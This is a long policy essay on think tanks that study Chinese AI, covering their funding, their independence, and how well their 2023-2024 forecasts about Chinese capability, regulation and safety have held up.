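Carnegie, which is not on the 2021 list, provides a rough comparison. In January 2023 Carnegie's Sheehan and two co-authors published a Brookings paper on whether democracies can cooperate with China on AI research. MERICS cites the paper several times in its study, including for a thought experiment about Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. If the laboratory had closed before its researchers published a major breakthrough, the Chinese state or military might have had privileged access to the technique. MERICS uses this example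 to argue that cutting China off could make Chinese AI research more secretive. That argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sanctions had made MERICS hostile to all contact. But because MERICS drew on Sheehan's paper for it, the agreement between MERICS and Sheehan isn't independent confirmation that they are right.

### Does being sanctioned prove independence?

The 2021 sanctions are good evidence that MERICS doesn't write to please Beijing, and some readers will trust it more because of them. But they don't show that MERICS is independent of European governments. Beijing also sanctioned a committee of the EU's member governments, which is not an independent source on China, and the German foreign ministry supported the 2023 study.

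The opposite worry, that sanctions make researchers more hostile to China, is plausible, although the 2023 study counts against it. Analysts who can't visit China lose friendly contacts who might correct a harsh interpretation. Young scholars who hope to do fieldwork there also have a good reason to apply elsewhere, so over time MERICS could end up with more people who never expected to go.

MERICS also has an incentive to be milder. The talks of November 2021 suggest that Beijing was open to lifting the sanctions, and an institute that wanted them lifted might avoid provoking Beijing. Readers can't observe any of these pressures directly, but they can check much of the work. Anyone can search OpenAlex for the same joint papers, and people who read Chinese can look up the policy documents that MERICS cites.

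## Forecasts checked against later events

Readers can't observe most of the pressures on MERICS or Carnegie, but they can check old predictions against what happened. Four predictions from 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to test. They concern the strength of Chinese models, a national AI law, the danger of an AI accident in China, and the place of safety on Beijing's agenda.

### "Years, not months"

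In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China progress faster. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023) replied in Foreign Affairs that such fears were overblown. Helen Toner worked at CSET and Jeffrey Ding writes ChinAI, so two of the three authors came from China research groups.

They wrote that Chinese language models trailed the competition by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. They expected that China would be held back by its reliance on foreign research, a weak economy, censorship, and the possible loss of American chips. They concluded that Washington could regulate from a position of strength.

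They did say that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but not what would make that likely. CSET's summary of the article leaves this qualification out.

The lag of two or three years that Toner, Xiao and Ding described shrank quickly. If it had lasted, the best Chinese model of January 2025 would have been about as good as American models from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. DeepSeek released R1 that month, and Singer and Sheehan judged it comparable to the most advanced American models. Toner, Xiao and Ding's actual prediction, that China did not appear "poised to surge ahead", was more modest and has held up. But a reader in 2023 would reasonably have expected a much longer American lead than the one that followed.

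Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the American lead over China in AI has narrowed to roughly two to three months, from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Such estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released, because outsiders can compare only models they can use.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models, the kind that most leading Chinese developers release, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ability. CAISI's estimate of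 eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro also relied partly on private tests. CAISI's research also found the gap widening, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*. About four months is a reasonable figure for public benchmarks in 2026, though the lag in ability may well be longer.

Some of the reasons behind the forecast were sound even though the lag shrank. Chinese developers did depend on foreign work. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, written with DigiChina, says many of them initially built on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. The forecast had compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, but such a cyclist can stay very close to the leaders, and free American models made following easier.

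Regulation slowed Chinese companies too, but only for a while. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that some companies waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI for industrial uses. Toner, Xiao and Ding were writing about the April 2023 draft rules, which the CAC softened the month after their article appeared.

The argument in 2023 was that the United States could safely regulate AI because China was far behind. In 2026 Sheehan reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules and largely caught up anyway. He doesn't think the rules caused this, and gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power. If the same conclusion follows whether China is weak or strong, it didn't depend much on the size of the gap. No one has tested it directly, since Congress hasn't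 passed the legislation that Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted. The dispute continues, with Marcus objecting in *An open letter to David Sacks* to a former White House adviser's use of China's progress to argue for minimal regulation.

None of the three authors appears to have published a review of the 2023 article. Ding now makes a different argument about Chinese weakness, which he had already made to the Senate in September 2023. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) said that China was poor at spreading new technology through its economy. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. DeepSeek's success doesn't refute this argument. But in the same issue he criticises Anthropic for ignoring contrary evidence, and he could have shown how to deal with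 such evidence by reviewing his own 2023 article.

### The national AI law

The Chinese government created the expectation of an AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft as a preparatory item for submission to the legislature, which showed interest but did not promise a date. The 2025 plan no longer listed it, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary covered by Geopolitechs.

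Singer and Sheehan recorded the delay in 2025 and explained that, after ChatGPT, the leadership wanted Chinese companies to catch up and preferred to adjust existing rules. Sheehan later used an official catchphrase, "small, fast, flexible", to describe the government's habit of adding one narrow rule at a time, which reduces its need for a comprehensive law.

The idea of AI legislation returned in 2026. In March the chairman of the legislature's standing committee promised more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). MLex also reported that in May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms. On 3 November an official of the economic planning agency repeated the promise.

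Caixin reported the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists what the legislature adopted on 6 November, including laws on Antarctica and water, and none of them is about AI. (It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.)

Forecasts of an AI law by 2025 were wrong, but it may also be wrong to treat the 2025 plan as the end of the idea. An entry in a legislative plan is decent evidence of what officials want, but it doesn't reliably show when they will do it. The planning official also spoke of building a whole system of AI laws and regulations, so "comprehensive legislation" might not mean a single statute.

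### A Chinese Chernobyl

A few days before Toner, Xiao and Ding called Chinese AI weak, Foreign Affairs published Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which described it as dangerous. The article began with Chernobyl. The superpowers had feared nuclear war, but the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor, operator errors and the government's poor handling of the crisis. Drexel and Kelley worked at CNAS, the think tank that later published Remler's report.

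In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, from August 2023, Drexel and Kelley thought an AI accident was most likely in China. Kelley blamed a loose safety culture, a history of mishandled crises, and "state-induced disaster amnesia", meaning the authorities suppress the memory of failures so nobody learns from them. She cited a survey in which about four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35 percent of Americans, though she added that optimism alone wasn't the problem. Drexel wanted the United States to monitor Chinese laboratories and keep limiting their access to chips.

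No AI disaster on that scale has become public in China. This counts only slightly against the forecast, because Drexel and Kelley gave no date or probability, and a rare event can easily fail to happen for a few years. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 percent a year, which would be very high, the chance of getting from May 2023 to December 2026 without one would still be 0.9 to the power of 3.5, or about 69 percent. At 1 percent a year it would be about 97 percent, so three and a half years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

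Their theory also predicts that the authorities would hide accidents. The authorities could hardly hide an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but they might hide smaller failures that outsiders could use to judge whether the risk was growing. Counting reported incidents by country would make the countries whose companies disclose the most look the most dangerous.

Some of the supporting claims are easier to check. Drexel's statement that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral" was already doubtful in 2023, because Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, had co-written a paper on catastrophe from AGI in 2021. Kelley didn't expect Chinese attitudes to become warier "anytime soon", and she underestimated how quickly officials would start writing about loss of control. The low share of Chinese models with published safety results does fit their view that Chinese developers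 put speed first.

The August interview came too early for Drexel and Kelley to assess their own forecast. In it, Drexel recommended Matt Sheehan's work to readers who wanted to follow AI in China. A year later, Sheehan published much of the evidence that Chinese views on safety were changing.

### Safety on Beijing's agenda

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, expected that catching up with the United States would remain a top priority for China, but wrote that work on safety "will likely rise in tandem". He also called binding international agreements "a long shot". Unlike the other forecasters, he named signs to watch for, mainly new institutions and rules requiring developers to test for certain risks.

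His article was right about the direction of change. The three TC260 frameworks, the company pledges and the growing number of safety papers all came with or after it. The record is more mixed on the specific signs he named. China launched CnAISDA in 2025, but it apparently had no staff or budget of its own, and China still has no binding rule that requires tests for frontier risk. In 2026 he reported that regulators had extended their attention beyond censorship to labels on AI content, psychological harm and lost jobs, which are mostly different concerns from the ones he wrote about in 2024.

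"In tandem" is also too vague for the forecast to be clearly wrong. He was right if it means that both safety work and capability would grow, but probably wrong if it means that safety would keep up, since Concordia found in 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

His caution about international agreements has been justified so far. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but not on limits to development. ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) offers one explanation. Toner said there was no agreement on what the problem was, and that the Chinese organisers of one discussion she attended were divided over whether to focus on superintelligence.

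Sheehan has returned to the subject several times, and his reports have not all been good news. He and Singer wrote in 2025 that months had passed after the party's 2024 plenum without clear signs of a government-connected safety institution. These follow-ups are the closest any of these forecasters has come to checking their own forecasts. Their weakness is that Sheehan supplies much of the evidence about the outcome as well as the forecast. However, the frameworks and the chatbot standard are public, so a sceptic can check the main points without him.

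### Why four cases aren't a score

These four cases are useful because they are well known and have fairly clear outcomes, but for the same reasons they aren't a fair sample. A proper score would start from every dated forecast by the same people. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. None of the four forecasts included a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

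When a forecast doesn't include a number, people can argue indefinitely over whether it failed. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected confident statements by people in AI safety that Chinese AI didn't matter much, and demanded that they admit their mistake after DeepSeek. One of the people quoted replied that his remark was two years old and that the world had changed since. Another commenter said the real prediction had been that China wouldn't be the first to build unsafe AGI, which DeepSeek hadn't disproved. Both replies have some merit, but they would be more convincing if the forecasters had said beforehand what would change their minds.

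Chip controls make the 2023 capability forecast harder to judge. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back. At first it mostly didn't, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. In testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen noted that DeepSeek reported training V3 for 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800s. At an estimated $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the idea that advanced models can be built without large numbers of the best American chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise attributes part of DeepSeek's success to flaws in how Washington had carried out the controls.

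The evidence since then is mixed. The Asia Society notes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. The controls may not work, or the gap might have closed completely without them. Sheehan thinks American companies regained some of their advantage in the year to June 2026, thanks to capital and computing power. The rules are also still changing. In 2023 Chinese laboratories could legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access, according to CNAS.

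The chip shortage that the 2023 authors described may have started to matter only after DeepSeek had caught up. If the gap widens again in 2027, their forecast will look more accurate than it did in January 2025, but that would be weak evidence that they foresaw this order of events. The same caution applies to Drexel and Kelley. An AI accident in China caused by a flaw copied from an American model would seem to confirm their forecast but would have little to do with disaster amnesia.

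### Officials and companies

The analysts were more accurate about officials than about companies. Sheehan saw where the official agenda was going, and he and Singer explained well why the AI law stalled. Even the 2023 article was accurate about how demanding the rules were. Chinese officials publish drafts, plans and standards, and they tend to repeat themselves, so a careful reader of Chinese can often tell what they are moving towards, though the AI law shows that it is much harder to predict when they will act.

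Government documents are less useful for forecasting technical progress. Toner, Xiao and Ding discussed Baidu, Huawei and the Beijing Academy of AI, which were sensible choices in June 2023. A hedge fund founded DeepSeek the following month, and even a skilled reader of government documents could not have foreseen that this new laboratory would close most of the gap with the United States.

A forecast about pacing requires knowledge of both officials and companies, since officials would sign an agreement and companies would have to slow down. It also depends on whether Beijing would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage, which none of these four forecasts tested.

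## Funding, disclosure and policy advocacy

Readers who can't verify a claim about Beijing's intentions can still find out who paid for the research behind it, and people on several sides of the dispute treat that funding as evidence of bias. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, which made many of the grants described here under its old name, Open Philanthropy. It has funded hawkish research, research by people who favour talks with China, and much research that both camps use.

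### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Georgetown University $55 million in January 2019 to launch CSET. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely.

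Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, made two more grants to CSET in 2021. It granted $8 million in January (*Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*) and $38.92 million over three years in August (*Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*). The three grants total about $102 million, which is consistent with CSET's announced total of more than $100 million.

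The Carnegie Endowment received about a hundredth as much from Coefficient Giving for research led by Matt Sheehan. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)* reproduces the notice of a first grant, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* records a second. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says in *Reducing global risks* that it also arranged $300,000 for the Endowment to inform policy on AI competition and host Track 2 dialogues. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation, lists three grants to the Endowment in 2024 under peace and security but doesn't show how much of that money went to AI research.

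MERICS relied entirely on Stiftung Mercator for funding from 2013 to 2018, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board*. In 2024 the foundation provided 52.6 percent of a €3.96 million budget, according to MERICS's *Transparency*. Governments supply much of the rest.

| Group | Main known funders | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Coefficient Giving; also Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and others | $55m (2019), $8m and $38.92m (2021) from Coefficient Giving |
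| Carnegie | Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge donors, Carnegie Corporation of New York, technology companies, foreign ministries | $597,717 (2022) and $443,732 (2025) from Coefficient Giving; $300,000 through Founders Pledge; $1.9m from Carnegie Corporation (2024) |
| MERICS | Stiftung Mercator; the German, French, Japanese and British governments; the European Commission; members | €12m from Mercator for 2024–2028; €500,000 a year from the German government; €240,233 from members (2024) |
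| DigiChina | Ford Foundation; earlier an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT | None |
| CNAS | Coefficient Giving, for "Red Lines" | None for the report |
| Concordia AI | None named in a profile of its founder | None |

DigiChina names its funders but gives no amounts. The Concordia row cites SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of the founder on a Singapore government website. The profile calls Concordia a social enterprise, a term that describes the organisation's purpose but not its sources of funding.

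CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands by the amount they gave. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the only donor in the top band, "$10,000,000+", so someone who read only that list could underestimate the funder's support by a factor of ten. If the list covers all gifts since 2019, and every other donor gave the maximum for its band, the others gave about $66 million in total and Coefficient Giving still supplied around 60 percent of the money. Its true share is probably much higher, because few donors give the maximum. For example, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $275,000 in 2024, while CSET lists Hewlett in the band from $1 million to just under $10 million.

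### Shared funders, different conclusions

Coefficient Giving funded Remler's hawkish "Red Lines" while also funding research led by Sheehan, who wants American and Chinese experts to share ways of testing models. Knowing who funded the work would not have helped readers predict either conclusion.

The funder's history with CNAS is an even clearer example. Years before "Red Lines", CNAS published "Technology Roulette", a report in which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report. CNAS has therefore used the same funder's money to warn both about Chinese AI and against fixating on superiority.

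CSET did not simply carry out its funder's wishes either. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set it up partly to counter the fixation on superiority, but former CSET staff later did key work on the 2022 chip controls. The funder might not see this as a failure, since Amodei, for example, defends chip controls on safety grounds.

Founders Pledge has also helped both camps. It highlights Carnegie's dialogues as well as work by the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which its community supported. That work presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese laboratories evade American chip controls, a finding that is very useful to hawks.

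Money probably has more influence on which questions researchers ask. Carnegie's 2025 grant came through a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, so a team that wanted to study Chinese factory wages would have needed another funder. Jordan Schneider made a similar point on ChinaTalk in May 2026, saying that funders focused on existential risk tend to give less attention to cyberattacks and lost jobs.

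This influence has limits. Sheehan has written about unemployment and AI companions, and Remler left loss of control largely to other researchers, although Coefficient Giving cares about it more than most other dangers. But the funder's influence may be growing. The same issue of ChinaTalk advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving for grantmakers with a China background and reported that Coefficient Giving planned to fund more work on the United States, China and AI. Analysts who hope for the next grant may choose topics they think the funder will support, even if nobody asks them to.

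Funders also pick people whose views they already know. When Founders Pledge explained why it had approached Carnegie, it wrote that great-power competition over AI could have "disastrous, dangerous consequences". If the project recommends dialogue, that may be because Founders Pledge chose people who already favored it, not because the money changed their minds.

### Accusations from three directions

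Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that a network linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, was drawing policymakers' attention to AI catastrophe and away from present harms.

CSET's origins raise the same suspicion. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible cost-effectively. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined the founding team. CSET says its topics come from policymakers' questions and from its own staff. The funding also continued after Matheny left. Open Philanthropy had said it would need to reconsider its support if he did, but Dewey Murdick was director by the time CSET announced the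 larger total.

Other accusations are about Chinese influence. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) collects several from around September 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the lack of "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign for a slowdown was manufactured. Trump said only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute claims to have traced money from a foreign billionaire to the coalition behind a proposed moratorium on data centres. These accusations are all aimed at campaigners, not at the China research groups.

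Sacks was also partly wrong about China. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that Concordia AI briefed OpenAI employees in October and that its discussions covered international efforts to slow the most powerful systems. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

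Siegel recalls a case from 1982, when President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement to freeze nuclear weapons. A Soviet-backed organisation had in fact funded some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on the movement. A payment is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't prove them false.

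American institutions have also faced scrutiny over their links to China. At a 2021 confirmation hearing, senators asked William Burns, Carnegie's former president, about the think tank's past relationship with the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong organisation with ties to the Chinese government. Burns replied that he had inherited the relationship and ended it because of concern about Chinese influence operations.

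Some of Carnegie's current links could attract similar questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024) lists the chief executive of CITIC Capital, a Chinese investment company, among Carnegie's trustees, and describes dialogues it organised with Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Neither link shows that Chinese money pays for Carnegie's AI research, but a hawk could reasonably want to know about both.

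The Human Rights Foundation criticises Western universities, including Stanford, for partnerships with Chinese state-backed AI laboratories. The complaint is about joint technical research, not the translation work of DigiChina, which is based at Stanford.

Chinese state media accuse American think tanks of serving Washington. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, lists think tanks among those spreading the idea of a "China AI Threat". Its strongest evidence is a Wired report on Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund with money from technology investors. Marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the group's message about China. This evidence concerns advertising and does not show who pays for research at CNAS or CSET.

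CNAS's standard reply, printed in Remler's report, is that it keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby or act for any outside interest. The accusation still has some truth, because governments choose some of the questions. According to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in Germany's lobbying register, the German research ministry paid MERICS in 2025 to study, among other things, how China uses civilian research for its military and how Europe contributes to this. MERICS says its funders have no influence on its findings. Its 2023 study, supported by the German foreign ministry, recommended keeping most research ties with China.

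### Rules meant to protect trust

Carnegie and CNAS take no institutional positions on policy, and the Carnegie Endowment has no separate political arm for lobbying. This makes it harder for a donor to buy either institution's endorsement of a bill, but it does little to prevent bias in individual reports, because authors can still argue for whatever they like.

CSET goes further and says it does not advocate for policies at all, though its publications may assess which actions "would promote security interests". The distinction is narrow, because an official who reads that a certain export control would promote American security will probably take it as a recommendation.

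MERICS's *Governance* promises that the institute will not lobby on specific legislation or take money from anti-democratic actors or anyone beholden to them. According to the lobbying register, MERICS spent between €40,001 and €50,000 on representing its interests in 2025. This doesn't contradict the promise, because the entry names no law that MERICS tried to change and describes the activity as explaining its research to politicians and officials. However, the German foreign ministry provides some of MERICS's core funding, and the head of the ministry's Asia division sits on its advisory board.

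Donor lists help less than they could. The list in Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* has no dates or amounts, and it still includes Facebook and Twitter under their old names. The Carnegie Endowment's page on the China AI Initiative names no funder. CSET has anonymous donors, and the register in which its staff declare outside interests is internal. MERICS gives the most detail, but one of its projects for the British foreign ministry is confidential. (Its register entry also gives Mercator's contribution as slightly more than all its donations combined. The discrepancy is less than €20,000 and probably a matter of bookkeeping.)

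Naming a funder is most useful in the publication itself. Remler does this in his acknowledgements. Sheehan names no funder in his July 2026 article on AI safety, although it was published during the two-year grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant may not have paid for the article, but readers would probably want to know about it.

Published sources protect readers better than any of these rules. If a DigiChina translation is accurate, it doesn't matter that the Ford Foundation paid for it. Funding matters more for claims that readers can't check, such as reports of private conversations.

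### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan, an analyst whom both camps cite for facts, recommends a policy of his own, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Meanwhile, American and Chinese experts would share information about new threats and ways of testing for them, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator. The official dialogue would cover the sensitive subjects, and Track 2 dialogues would cover the rest.

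Sheehan expects the process to make models in both countries safer and to give each government more knowledge of the other's safeguards. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win. The process doesn't require trust, because the Americans would judge how well Chinese officials understand a risk rather than rely on their promises.

The most obvious objection is that learning to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan accepts this and suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can reliably calculate such figures before sharing a technique. When the details are too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

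He also rejects any bargain in which China does more on safety in exchange for looser US chip controls. He thinks safety requires a sustained desire to solve hard problems, which a government can't supply as a reluctant concession, and that the United States should walk away if a concession is all China offers. This argument is persuasive for research but less so for verifiable limits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Siegel mentions, let the superpowers inspect each other's facilities, so inspectors could count missiles even if the host government was reluctant.

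Sheehan thinks binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. He concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

His position will disappoint both hawks like Remler, who want to test Chinese models without talking to Beijing, and MIRI, which wants an international halt. This makes it harder to argue that he is writing for either camp, though it doesn't make him right.

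A better way to look for bias is to compare what he says as an advocate with what he says elsewhere. In May he told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of American testing. In July he wrote only that frontier safety research was a newer field in China. The July wording is more favorable to China, but leaving out the weak testing did not help his argument, because in May he had cited it as a reason to share methods. He also wrote in July that Chinese regulation had not "dramatically" slowed innovation, and left out his own finding that some companies waited months for approval. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the July article would get a more positive impression of the rules.

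His judgement about dialogue is harder to check. He says it often becomes "abundantly clear" in these meetings whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Donors pay Carnegie and other organisations to hold such meetings, which gives them a financial interest in that view. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes a $200,000 grant to INHR, which runs dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and argues that such dialogues keep channels open when official relations deteriorate.

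It is unknown whether the proposal has cost Sheehan any credibility with hawks. Remler cited his work in June, but that was a month before the article came out. Siegel quoted him in September as an interpreter of Chinese state media, but she wasn't writing as a hawk. Citations are also poor evidence of trust, because people often cite a source they distrust when it has the only English description of a document. ChinaTalk gave CSET its first "think tank of the year" award, which is a sign of respect, though from a newsletter in the same small field.

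The claim that both camps trust these groups rests on the fact that both camps use them. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of that trust, though one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show congressional staff from both parties the same summary of a Chinese regulation, tell half of them that Carnegie wrote it and the other half that CNAS did, and ask how much they believed it.
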